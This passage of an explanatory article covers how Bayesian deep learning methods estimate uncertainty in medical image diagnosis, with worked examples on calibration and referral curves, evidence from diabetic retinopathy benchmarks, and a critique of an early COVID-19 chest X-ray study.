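# Uncertainty estimates from Bayesian deep learning in medical image diagnosis and COVID-19 chest X-rays

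## COVID-19 on chest X-rays and how a network estimates its uncertainty

Bayesian deep learning is a family of methods that make a neural network return a measure of uncertainty along with its prediction, which in medicine is usually a diagnosis from an image. If a network gives a chest X-ray a 0.94 probability of COVID-19, that number is of limited use to a doctor who doesn't know whether such predictions are right 94% of the time or 70%. With a trustworthy uncertainty score, a hospital could accept the predictions with low uncertainty and send the other images to a radiologist, which the literature calls referral.

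From the spring of 2020, many research groups applied these methods to COVID-19 and commonly reported higher uncertainty on the images their networks got wrong. The importance of this finding depends partly on the disease, which X-rays do not always show, and partly on what the uncertainty scores measure.

### What a chest X-ray shows of COVID-19

The reference test for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, is RT-PCR (reverse transcription polymerase chain reaction). A laboratory copies any viral RNA in a nose or throat swab into DNA and multiplies the DNA until there is enough to detect. The test needs specialist equipment and takes at least 24 hours, according to Cochrane's 2022 review *How accurate is chest imaging for diagnosing COVID-19?* In 2020 the wait could be longer, averaging 2.5 days in *A Characteristic Chest Radiographic Pattern in the Setting of the COVID-19 Pandemic*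 (2020). Kerpel, Apter and colleagues noted in *Diagnostic and Prognostic Value of Chest Radiographs for COVID-19 at Presentation* (2020) that some places did not have enough test kits.

A chest X-ray, or radiograph, is a single projection image. It is quicker and cheaper than a CT scan, in which a computer combines many X-ray images into a three-dimensional one. Nearly every hospital has X-ray equipment. Staff can wheel a portable machine to the bedside and clean it easily, and for that reason the American College of Radiology suggested portable X-rays as a way to limit cross-infection, according to *Chest x-ray findings and temporal lung changes in patients with COVID-19 pneumonia*. However, people to read the images were scarce. In *Estimating Uncertainty and Interpretability in Deep Learning for Coronavirus (COVID-19) Detection*, Ghoshal and Tucker (2020) argued, as was usual that spring,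 that an automatic reader could help with screening because reading by hand takes time and cases were rising.

RT-PCR also misses infections. *False-negative results of initial RT-PCR assays for COVID-19* pooled 34 studies and estimated that the first test was negative in 13% of people with confirmed infection, though estimates from individual studies ranged from 1.8% to 58%. The timing of the test explains part of this. *Insight into the practical performance of RT-PCR testing for SARS-CoV-2* used data from 60 people with symptoms to estimate a 34% chance of a false negative on the day symptoms began and 11% four days later.

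Chest radiographs, however, miss more cases. *Frequency and Distribution of Chest Radiographic Findings in Patients Positive for COVID-19* (2020) followed 64 patients admitted to four hospitals. The first radiograph was abnormal in 44 of them (69%) and normal in the other 20 (31%). The findings were most severe 10 to 12 days after symptoms began, which is late for a screening test. Radiographs miss cases partly because the hazy patches typical of the disease can be too thin to show and the diaphragm can hide patches low in the lung, as *Diagnostic imaging in COVID-19 pneumonia* explains.

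Patients with milder illness have normal radiographs more often. Weinstock, Echenique and colleagues collected 636 radiographs of infected patients from urgent-care centres around New York in March 2020, and radiologists read 371 of them (58.3%) as normal. Those radiologists knew that every patient had COVID-19, which probably made them more likely to report abnormalities; the original readings had classed 73.6% as normal. One of the eleven radiologists read 14% of a batch as normal and another read 86%, although their batches were different. *A comparison of CXR-CAD software to radiologists in identifying COVID-19* (Linsen, Kamoun and colleagues, 2025) found normal radiographs in only 10.7% of 540 infected patients at hospitals in Malawi and Zambia. The share of normal radiographs therefore ranges from about a tenth to well over half, depending on how ill the patients are and who reads the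 images.

An abnormal radiograph does not confirm COVID-19 either, because other lung diseases look similar. Sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. Cochrane pooled 17 studies of chest X-rays, with 8,529 participants, and found a sensitivity of 73.1% and a specificity of 73.3%. Individual studies vary widely depending on what counts as a positive reading. When the readers in *A Characteristic Chest Radiographic Pattern* accepted only one typical pattern, specificity was 96.6% but sensitivity fell to 15.5%. When Kerpel and colleagues counted any opacity in the lung, their two readers reached sensitivities of 87% and 69%, with specificities of only 25% and 27%. The reader's experience also matters. In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography in high COVID-19 prevalence setting*, an expert and a pair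 of residents had similar sensitivity (79.0% and 75.1%), but the expert's specificity was much higher (81.2% versus 57.9%).

Among 1,000 people with suspected COVID-19, half of them infected, a reader with Cochrane's average accuracy would give about 501 a negative reading, and about 135 of those would be infected. The best estimate a network can give for a radiograph that looks clear is therefore a 27% probability of infection, and an estimate near zero would be wrong however healthy the lungs appear. Better image recognition cannot remove this uncertainty if the image does not contain the missing information.

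Policy later moved away from imaging as a first diagnostic step, and Linsen and colleagues report that many developers withdrew their COVID-19 X-ray software as payment for it ended. Linsen's team still tested two formerly commercial programs on their African patients. The better one gave a randomly chosen infected patient a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one 70% of the time, about as good as the radiologists. The other did so 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

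### From an image to a probability

A diagnostic network takes the brightness of every pixel, combines these numbers layer by layer using a very large set of adjustable numbers (its weights), and ends with one score, or logit, for each possible diagnosis. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

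Suppose a network's scores for one radiograph are 1 for normal, 2 for other pneumonia and 5 for COVID-19. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities by taking their exponentials, 2.7, 7.4 and 148.4, and dividing each by their sum, which gives 0.017, 0.047 and 0.936. Subtracting 100 from all three scores would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. There is also no output for "none of these", so an X-ray of a knee still gets three probabilities that add up to 1, and one of them may be close to 1. For this reason, Gheiji and colleagues (2026) warn in *UQMIA*, a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, that a high softmax score does not show that the network was trained on similar cases.

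Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, illustrate the problem with an idealised two-class network. The training data determine the network's score only within a certain range of inputs. Far outside that range, the score continues in the same direction, and softmax converts it to a probability of 1.

High probabilities can mislead on familiar images as well. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a 5-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network from 2016 on a standard set of small photographs. The old network's average confidence, meaning the probability of the class it chose, closely matched its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which improves as the probability of the correct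 label rises. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the objective can improve further only if those probabilities move closer to 1. During part of one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities on the same test images got worse.

### Averaging over many networks

Ordinary training produces a single set of weights. But a small collection of X-rays (Ghoshal and Tucker had 68 images of COVID-19) is too small to determine millions of weights, so many quite different sets of weights fit the data about equally well. These sets may give different answers on a new image, and a single network cannot show that disagreement.

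The Bayesian approach keeps all the settings. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weights before any data, and updates it with the training data $D$ to get the posterior $p(w \mid D)$, which says how plausible each complete set of weights $w$ is after the data have come in. The prediction for a new image $x$ is an average over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

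Here $p(y \mid x, w)$ is the softmax probability that the network with weights $w$ assigns to diagnosis $y$. Every possible setting of the weights contributes to the prediction in proportion to its posterior probability.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of practical size. Computing the posterior requires dividing by another integral over every setting of the weights, which has no exact formula because of the network's layers. Trying every combination is also infeasible, since even two values for each of a million weights would give $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ networks. Practical methods therefore draw a limited number $T$ of weight settings and approximate the integral by averaging their predictions, $\bar{p} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p(y \mid x, w_t)$. The two usual methods differ in how they obtain these settings.

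**MC dropout.** Dropout began as a training trick. At every training step it switches off a random selection of the network's units, which keeps the network from depending too heavily on any of them. Normally all the units are back on when the network makes predictions. MC (Monte Carlo) dropout, Gal and Ghahramani's proposal, leaves the randomness in place:

1. Train a network with dropout in the usual way, for instance with each unit in the chosen layer off half the time.
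2. Run the new image through the network with dropout still active, which gives one set of class probabilities.
3. Repeat this $T$ times, with a fresh random selection of units each time.
4. Average the $T$ sets of probabilities to get the prediction, and take their spread as the uncertainty.

They showed theoretically that training with dropout amounts to fitting an approximate distribution over weights to the posterior of a known statistical model, the deep Gaussian process. The method appealed in practice because it needs no retraining, and about ten passes already give a reasonable estimate. In one demonstration, they gradually rotated an image of a 1 and fed it to a network that recognises handwritten digits. After some rotation the network classified the image as a 5, sometimes with a softmax output close to 1, but over 100 passes the output for that class was spread across almost the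 whole range from 0 to 1.

In a second experiment, they trained networks on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide and had them predict well past its end. Without MC dropout, the network gave a plainly wrong value with no sign of uncertainty. With MC dropout, the value was still wrong, but the spread of its predictions was wide. The width depended on the activation function, the non-linear rule that each unit applies. With ReLU, a common choice, the spread kept growing away from the data, while with TanH it levelled off. The uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends partly on the network's design.

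**Deep ensembles.** Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, doubted that dropout deserved its Bayesian reading. A sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the training data, they argued, and a dropout rate that nobody tuned on those data does not. They preferred to see MC dropout as an average over many networks that share weights, and proposed averaging networks that share nothing:

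1. Choose a network and train it with a proper scoring rule, an objective that is best, on average, when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. The usual cross-entropy loss already qualifies.
2. Make several copies with different random starting weights. Five is the default they recommend.
3. Train each copy separately on the full training set, shuffled differently each time.
4. Average the class probabilities of all the copies.

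Their method also has an optional step that trains on slightly perturbed images. They tried training each copy on its own random resample of the data, a standard technique with other kinds of model, but this made results worse, presumably because each resample holds only about 63% of the distinct examples. On their benchmarks, deep ensembles matched or beat MC dropout and gave higher uncertainty on images from classes absent from training. The ensembles need five rounds of training instead of the one that dropout needs.

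Lakshminarayanan and colleagues present deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian networks. Part of their argument is that Bayesian averaging assumes the true model is among the candidates and in effect looks for the single best one, whereas an ensemble combines its networks into a more powerful model. They therefore expect ensembles to do better when the true model is not among the candidates. They also caution that even exact Bayesian averaging comes with no guarantee under distribution shift, when images differ from the training images, such as those from another hospital.

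### Two kinds of uncertainty and how to measure them

Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little knowledge or data, and more data could reduce it. A network trained on 68 COVID-19 radiographs has a lot of this uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image or the label itself, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. Ghoshal and Tucker list the random arrival of photons at the X-ray detector, overlapping classes and wrong labels as sources. The last two apply directly to COVID-19, because an infected patient with clear lungs looks like a healthy one on an X-ray, and an RT-PCR test that misses an infection puts the wrong label on the image.

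The usual scores rest on entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Predictive entropy applies it to the averaged probabilities:

$$H[\bar{p}] = -\sum_{c} \bar{p}_c \ln \bar{p}_c$$

It is zero when one class has probability 1, and with two classes it is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the single runs:

$$\mathrm{MI} = H[\bar{p}] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H[p_t]$$

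Many papers call mutual information BALD, after the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. In the standard reading, which *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) sets out for two classes, predictive entropy is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the runs is the aleatoric part, which would remain even if the true model were known, and mutual information is the epistemic part.

Two example images show what the subtraction does. Every run gives image A a COVID-19 probability of 0.5. Image B gets 0.95 in half the runs and 0.05 in the other half.

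| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged probability of COVID-19 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy (total) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average entropy of single runs (aleatoric) | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0 | 0.49 |

The 0.20 comes from $-0.95 \ln 0.95 - 0.05 \ln 0.05 = 0.05 + 0.15$. The averaged probability and the predictive entropy do not distinguish the two images, but the individual runs do. Every run gives an uncertain prediction for image A, whereas the runs give confident, conflicting predictions for image B. Training on more labelled images like B would probably resolve that conflict, while the ambiguity in A would remain even with more images like it.

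*JUCAL* (2026), which adjusts the two parts separately for ensembles, draws the same contrast and adds a qualification. For image B, it is safer to conclude only that the epistemic uncertainty is high than to read the low 0.20 as meaning that the image is clear, because runs that contradict each other are an unreliable measure of how clear an image is. Low mutual information needs similar care, since it shows only that the runs agree. Five networks that all learned the same shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training images but has nothing to do with the disease, will give the same wrong answer.

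Terminology in the COVID-19 papers can be loose. For instance, Ghoshal and Tucker estimate epistemic uncertainty with predictive entropy, which by the formula above is the total uncertainty.

### Why the two kinds are hard to separate

The formulas divide the total uncertainty into two parts, but these tend to rise and fall together. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a large 2024 benchmark on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in which the rank correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates was 0.88 or more across the methods that yield a distribution over predictions. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the images fall in the same order under both estimates. The same paper describes a test of whether each estimate responds only to its own kind of uncertainty. No method passed in full, though deep ensembles came closest. In one comparison, the correlation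 between the epistemic estimate and the true aleatoric uncertainty was 0.985 for a pretrained network and 0.312 for a network trained from scratch. This is relevant because groups with few COVID-19 images, including Ghoshal and Tucker, usually started from pretrained networks.

Medical images show the same pattern. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, trained 19 combinations of methods on lung CT scans, MRI scans of throat tumours and photographs of the retina. In every combination with an epistemic component, the epistemic part averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric part, so the total was nearly equal to the aleatoric part. The problem was worse for MC dropout than for ensembles, and scaling up the epistemic part by a constant did not help. The networks outlined structures pixel by pixel, so the result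 applies to whole-image diagnosis only by analogy, although the formulas are the same.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a finite number of networks, some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty cannot occur, and that at high confidence the aleatoric part must be larger. For example, if five networks give an average probability of 0.95, the epistemic share is largest when four of them give 1 and one gives 0.75. Even then, the total entropy is 0.20, of which 0.11 is aleatoric and 0.09 epistemic. With twenty networks and the same average, nineteen could give 1 and one could give 0, which would make all the uncertainty epistemic. Larger ensembles ease the problem, though few medical groups train twenty networks.

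### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to its predictions match how often those predictions are correct. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with probability 0.8 should be right. Checking calibration requires many predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions:

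$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\, \bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $n$ the total. With 100 invented predictions in three bins:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.65 (13) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.85 | 0.80 (24) | 0.05 | 0.015 |
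| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.88 (44) | 0.10 | 0.050 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.065. Most of it comes from the top bin, where six wrong answers had an average confidence of about 0.98. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. Here it is 0.10.

A classifier can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The classifier in the table is right on 81 of 100 images. If it gave every image a confidence of 0.81, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which images a radiologist should see. Studies therefore need to measure calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones separately.

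Overconfidence of the kind in the table is fairly easy to reduce. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number before the softmax, often worked best among the corrections they tried. With a temperature of 2, the scores 1, 2 and 5 from the earlier example give COVID-19 a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.94. The predicted class does not change, so accuracy stays the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out. With two classes, the ranking of images by confidence does not change either, so the correction improves the probabilities without making mistakes any easier to find. Choosing the temperature also requires held-out images, which Guo and colleagues assume come from the same distribution as the images the network will be used on.

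## Diabetic retinopathy and the referral of uncertain images

The first large medical test of whether uncertainty estimates can be used to find a network's mistakes used photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Diabetes can damage the retina, and this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness among working-age people in developed countries. Timely treatment can prevent sight loss, so screening programmes photograph the eyes of many people who feel well. Clinicians then grade each photograph from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced form), but this grading takes more time than many health services have.

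Leibig, Allken and colleagues noted in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017) that nobody had yet applied Bayesian methods to medical problems of the size that deep networks can handle. They took as their example a junior doctor who asks a senior colleague about a difficult case. A network could similarly refer uncertain cases to a doctor if its mistakes were mostly among its uncertain predictions.

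### Dropout on 53,576 photographs

Leibig and colleagues took their main data from a 2015 contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The contest supplied 35,126 photographs for training and 53,576 for testing, and about 73% of them showed no retinopathy. The team reduced the five grades to "healthy" or "diseased" in two ways, with disease starting at either the mild or the moderate grade. They also tested their networks on Messidor, a public collection of 1,200 photographs not used in training.

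They started from the weights of the network that had come fifth in the contest and added dropout after every convolutional layer (a layer that scans the image for local patterns), switching off each unit 20% of the time. At higher rates, training had trouble converging. Each photograph then went through the network 100 times, which took less than 200 milliseconds. The average of the 100 outputs was the prediction, and their standard deviation was the uncertainty. An average above 0.5 counted as diseased. For example, one photograph with an average of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14 was correctly labelled healthy. Another, with an average of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27, was wrongly labelled diseased.

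For the mild-grade task, referring the most uncertain 20% of the test photographs raised accuracy on the rest to at least 90%, compared with about 87% when a random 20% were referred. These figures imply that the network had mislabelled roughly a quarter of the photographs referred for uncertainty, about twice the 13% error rate across all photographs. The other three quarters were referred to a human even though the network had labelled them correctly.

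Referral also improved the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. When moderate or worse retinopathy counted as disease, referring 30% of the photographs raised the AUC from 0.927 to 0.956 on the Kaggle set and from 0.955 to 0.978 on Messidor.

Leibig and colleagues concluded that these gains required a Bayesian method. When they ranked the photographs by the entropy of the ordinary softmax output, with dropout off, referring up to about 30% of them in the mild-grade task gave worse results than random referral. Their other results weaken this conclusion a little, because the ordinary output of the original contest network did help identify its mistakes. The entropy of the averaged prediction also worked about as well as the standard deviation, so much of the benefit may have come from averaging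 100 outputs.

### How to build a referral curve

A referral curve shows how a network performs on the images it keeps as more and more of the uncertain ones go to a human reader:

1. Sort the test images by uncertainty.
2. Remove a given share of them, starting with the most uncertain.
3. Measure the accuracy (or the AUC) on the images that remain.
4. Repeat for every share from zero to nearly all.

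Suppose a network classifies ten images and gets seven right. From most to least uncertain, its answers are wrong, right, wrong, right, right, right, right, wrong, right, right.

| Images referred | Correct among those kept | Accuracy | Random referral, on average | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 7 of 9 | 78% | 70% | 78% |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 70% | 88% |
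| 3 | 6 of 7 | 86% | 70% | 100% |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 70% | 100% |
| 8 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Random referral removes right and wrong answers in proportion, so average accuracy on the kept images stays at 70% however many go to the reader. A useful uncertainty score has to do better than this. The score in the example does so at almost every step, but the third mistake has low uncertainty and is kept until the eighth of the ten images is referred. Until then, accuracy falls each time a correctly classified image goes to the reader. After seven referrals it is 67% (2 of 3), just below the average for random referral.

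Referring images by an uncertainty score can do worse than referring them at random, although Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) describe random referral as the worst case in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. This happens when the score tends to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, as with the softmax entropy in Leibig and colleagues' mild-grade task.

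### What the curve leaves out

The accuracy on a referral curve covers only the images that the network keeps. If a share $r$ goes to a human reader, the accuracy of the whole system is

$$A = (1 - r)\,A_{\text{kept}} + r\,A_{\text{reader}}$$

In the example with three referred images, this is $0.7 \times 0.857 + 0.3 \times A_{\text{reader}}$. A perfect reader would bring the system to 90%. A reader who is right 73% of the time, Cochrane's average for chest X-rays of suspected COVID-19, would bring it to 82%, below the 86% on the curve. A reader who classified only one of the three images correctly would add nothing, since the network had already classified one correctly.

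The referred images may also be harder than average for people to diagnose. Leibig and colleagues looked at patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, which makes their overall diagnosis unclear. At one uncertainty threshold, these patients accounted for nearly 20% of the referred images and about 8% of the kept ones.

Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike, although missing a disease that threatens sight is much worse than sending a healthy person for a check-up. *Not Just How Much, But Where* measures how often a Bayesian network misses disease after referring the most uncertain 20% of a pool of 39,970 retinal photographs. The network labelled 44% of the remaining eyes with moderate or worse retinopathy as safe when the images were ranked by highest class probability, 40% when they were ranked by predictive entropy and 34% when they were ranked by mutual information.

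The best score, at 30%, considered only the grades that need treatment. It uses the share of the mutual information that comes from one grade $k$, which is approximately

$$C_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{2\,\bar{p}_k}$$

where $\bar{p}_k$ is the average probability of that grade over the runs and $\mathrm{Var}[p_k]$ is its variance. The division matters because a probability that averages close to zero cannot vary much, so the plain variance hardly registers disagreement about a rare, severe grade. The advantage depended on the Bayesian method, however. With MC dropout, this score did only about as well as mutual information over the whole curve, and a different one came first.

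The curve shows workload only as the share of images referred. Band and colleagues suggest that a clinic could set a target accuracy and read off how many images its experts would have to review, or start from the number they can review and read off the accuracy. In screening, however, a positive result from the network also sends the patient to an eye doctor, which adds to the workload. *Beyond the Model* accounts for this by holding sensitivity fixed and comparing how many unnecessary referrals each decision strategy produces.

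Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, trained small final layers on top of RETFound, a network pretrained on retinal photographs. The best one referred 73 of 366 photographs and missed no diseased eye among the other 293. But Mardhani's figures imply that it classified 143 of those 293 as diseased, so 216 photographs would still need human attention, not only the 73 it referred.

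Lowering the same model's probability threshold for calling an eye diseased, without referral, also eliminated the missed cases and produced 221 positive results. The two approaches therefore involve people in nearly the same number of cases. But if the readers judged all 73 photographs correctly, referral would send 168 cases to an eye doctor instead of 221.

### Photographs from another country

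Leibig and colleagues' networks did better on Messidor than on the Kaggle photographs, so Messidor was a fairly easy test of distribution shift. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) turned the referral test into a public benchmark. Band and colleagues expanded that benchmark into RETINA, which used a larger network, more methods and two kinds of shift.

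They compared an ordinary network, MC dropout and four forms of variational inference, which trains a distribution over the weights to be as close as possible to the posterior. The simplest form, mean-field variational inference, gives every weight its own average and spread, independent of the other weights. Another, the rank-1 method, keeps most weights fixed and makes only a small set of multipliers random. They also built ensembles of three networks for each method. The ensemble of ordinary networks is called a deep ensemble. They tried at least 32 settings per method and repeated the chosen training run six times. They ranked the images for referral by predictive entropy.

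In one test, the networks trained on the Kaggle photographs, excluding the two most serious grades, and then had to recognise 3,524 eyes with those grades as diseased. MC dropout was right on 86.4% of them and the ordinary network on 74.4%. When the more uncertain half were referred, accuracy on the rest rose to 99.5% and 93.2% respectively.

The other test moved the networks from the Kaggle photographs, which Band and colleagues treat as American, to 2,929 photographs from India. These came from different cameras and patients and were noisier. Before any referral, every method had a higher AUC on the Indian photographs than on the American ones. Referral gave a different picture:

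| Method | AUC, US, none → 70% referred | AUC, India, none → 70% referred | Accuracy, India, none → 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.4 → 94.9 | 92.2 → 55.4 | 86.2 → 85.4 |
| MC dropout | 91.4 → 97.4 | 94.0 → 65.3 | 86.8 → 88.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 → 95.0 | 94.2 → 67.4 | 87.5 → 90.1 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 83.3 → 88.2 | 91.4 → 93.0 | 84.1 → 92.7 |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 85.4 → 89.2 | 93.2 → 94.2 | 87.0 → 94.0 |
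| Ensemble of rank-1 networks | 89.5 → 91.6 | 94.1 → 92.4 | 88.3 → 93.8 |

On the American photographs, MC dropout was the best single network and its ensemble was the best method overall. On the Indian photographs, referral lowered the AUC of most methods, and the ordinary network ended close to 50%, the level of random guessing. Only mean-field variational inference and the ensembles of mean-field and rank-1 networks still had an AUC above 90% after 70% of the images were referred. Mean-field variational inference had been among the weakest methods on the American photographs, so a hospital choosing a method by those results would probably have rejected it.

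Band and colleagues took the falling AUC as a sign that the uncertainty was no better than random referral. The accuracy results were less negative, since accuracy rose for most methods, though by only 1.4 points for MC dropout. The two measures can diverge if nearly all the kept photographs get the same, mostly correct label. The few wrongly labelled photographs are then confident mistakes, which barely change the accuracy but lower the AUC. In screening, such mistakes matter most because nobody would check them.

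The uncertainty scores also did not flag the Indian photographs as unfamiliar. With MC dropout, a randomly chosen Indian photograph had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen American one only 38% of the time, although accuracy was lower on the Indian photographs and expected calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Leibig and colleagues had similarly found lower average uncertainty on Messidor than on photographs from the training source. Everyday photographs of objects and animals had the highest average uncertainty, but even these were hard to distinguish from the Kaggle eye photographs by this score.

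When Band and colleagues used 733 further photographs from the new setting, India, to tune each method but not to train it, both the accuracy and the referral curves improved markedly.

### Retinal studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent work supports the finding that uncertainty is less useful on images from other sources, and it casts doubt on the need for Bayesian methods. Scores are still high when the training and test images come from the same pool. *Uncertainty-aware diabetic retinopathy detection using deep learning enhanced by Bayesian approaches* (2025) reports 97.68% accuracy with MC dropout on two combined collections, but because the collections were pooled, the result does not show how well the network would perform at a new clinic.

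Mardhani tested this on a second collection, called DDR. The model that had missed no diseased eyes after referral on the first collection missed 616 of 844 on DDR before referral. Referring the 20% of images with the highest entropy left 519 missed cases, more than the roughly 493 expected from referring a random 20%. A Bayesian final layer trained on DDR itself did much better. Referring the same share of images cut its missed cases from 129 to 72, compared with about 103 for random referral.

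Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent comparison in *Beyond Accuracy*, using more than 242,000 photographs from 32 collections and covering three eye diseases. They tested three models on each disease, and in all nine cases the spread of a five-member ensemble's predictions was worse at ranking mistakes than the plain softmax probability. The ensemble's predictive entropy did about as well as the softmax. This contradicts Leibig and colleagues' claim that referral needs a Bayesian method, but the test put ensembles at a disadvantage. The five members shared a frozen pretrained network and differed only in their final layer, so their predictions could vary less than those of five separately trained networks.

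Jebeli and colleagues also measured the share of images a model could decide by itself with at most 5% errors. For diabetic retinopathy, this share was never more than 6%. Their retinopathy models were fairly weak, with AUCs of about 0.8 before referral, and an uncertainty estimate that ranks mistakes well cannot make up for a classifier that makes so many. For glaucoma, averaging one model's predictions over 20 slightly altered copies of each photograph raised the share from 44% to 61%, but the same technique made the uncertainty ranking worse for retinopathy.

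### From eyes to chest X-rays

The first COVID-19 studies used much the same design as Leibig and colleagues. Ghoshal and Tucker applied a form of MC dropout to a pretrained network, compared the uncertainty of correct and incorrect predictions, and simulated referral to radiologists. But they had only 68 COVID-19 images, while Leibig and colleagues had thousands of diseased eyes in their test set alone. With so few images, one or two confident mistakes can change the shape of a referral curve.

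Clinicians diagnose retinopathy from the photograph itself, so an expert who receives an uncertain image can usually reach a diagnosis by examining it more closely. This does not work for COVID-19 when an infected patient's lungs appear clear on the chest X-ray.

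## The first COVID-19 study and its correlation of 0.99

In March 2020 Ghoshal and Tucker estimated the uncertainty of a neural network's COVID-19 diagnoses from chest X-rays. They wanted to know whether the uncertainty would help a radiologist working with the network, rather than to build the most accurate detector. Their main evidence was a rank correlation of 0.99 between the network's uncertainty and its prediction error. Among the studies reviewed in the survey *Deep Learning Approaches for Detecting COVID-19 From Chest X-Ray Images*, theirs is the one that dealt with model uncertainty. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* repeated in 2023 that the uncertainty was highly correlated with accuracy.

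If an error is simply a wrong diagnosis, the correlation of 0.99 cannot be taken at face value. At face value, it would mean that uncertainty sorts predictions almost exactly by how wrong they are, so a hospital could use it to find nearly every mistake.

### The images and the training

Ghoshal and Tucker took 68 radiographs of COVID-19 patients from a public GitHub collection and added 1,583 normal radiographs, 2,786 of bacterial pneumonia and 1,504 of other viral pneumonia from a Kaggle collection, for a total of 5,941. Because all the COVID-19 images came from a different source than the rest, a network can learn to recognise the source instead of the disease.

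They used 80% of the images for training and 20% for testing. That leaves about 1,188 test images, of which about 14 would show COVID-19. Even if the network had recognised all 14, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 77% to 100%. If it had missed all 14, its overall accuracy would have fallen by only 1.2 percentage points.

The network was ResNet50V2, a 50-layer image classifier pretrained on other images. Ghoshal and Tucker added fully connected layers on top, which connect every unit to every unit of the layer below, and trained for 25 epochs (passes through the training images). They checked accuracy on a validation set after each epoch and kept the best version. However, they describe only a training set and a test set. If they used the test images for validation, the test results are too good, because they would have picked the version that did best on those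 images. They also do not mention keeping all of a patient's images in the same set.

Missing a case of COVID-19 is worse than raising a false alarm, so the study gave COVID-19 images a weight of 50 in the training loss, compared with 2 for normal and bacterial images and 1 for viral ones. The 68 COVID-19 images make up 1.1% of the collection but carry about a quarter of the total weight (3,400 out of 13,642). The printed formula for the loss lacks the logarithm that cross-entropy needs, presumably by mistake.

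Weights like these change what the output probabilities mean. A network that minimises a weighted loss perfectly will output, for each class, the true probability times the weight, rescaled so that the outputs add up to 1. Suppose that 10% of the radiographs with a certain appearance come from COVID-19 patients and 90% from healthy people. The output for COVID-19 is then

$$\frac{50 \times 0.1}{50 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 0.9} = 0.74$$

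The network would classify all these people as infected and be wrong nine times out of ten. Its entropy between "normal" and "COVID-19" would be highest where the true chance of infection is about 4%. This bias towards COVID-19 may suit a screening programme meant to catch every case, but it makes the entropy a poor guide to how often the network is wrong.

### Dropweights

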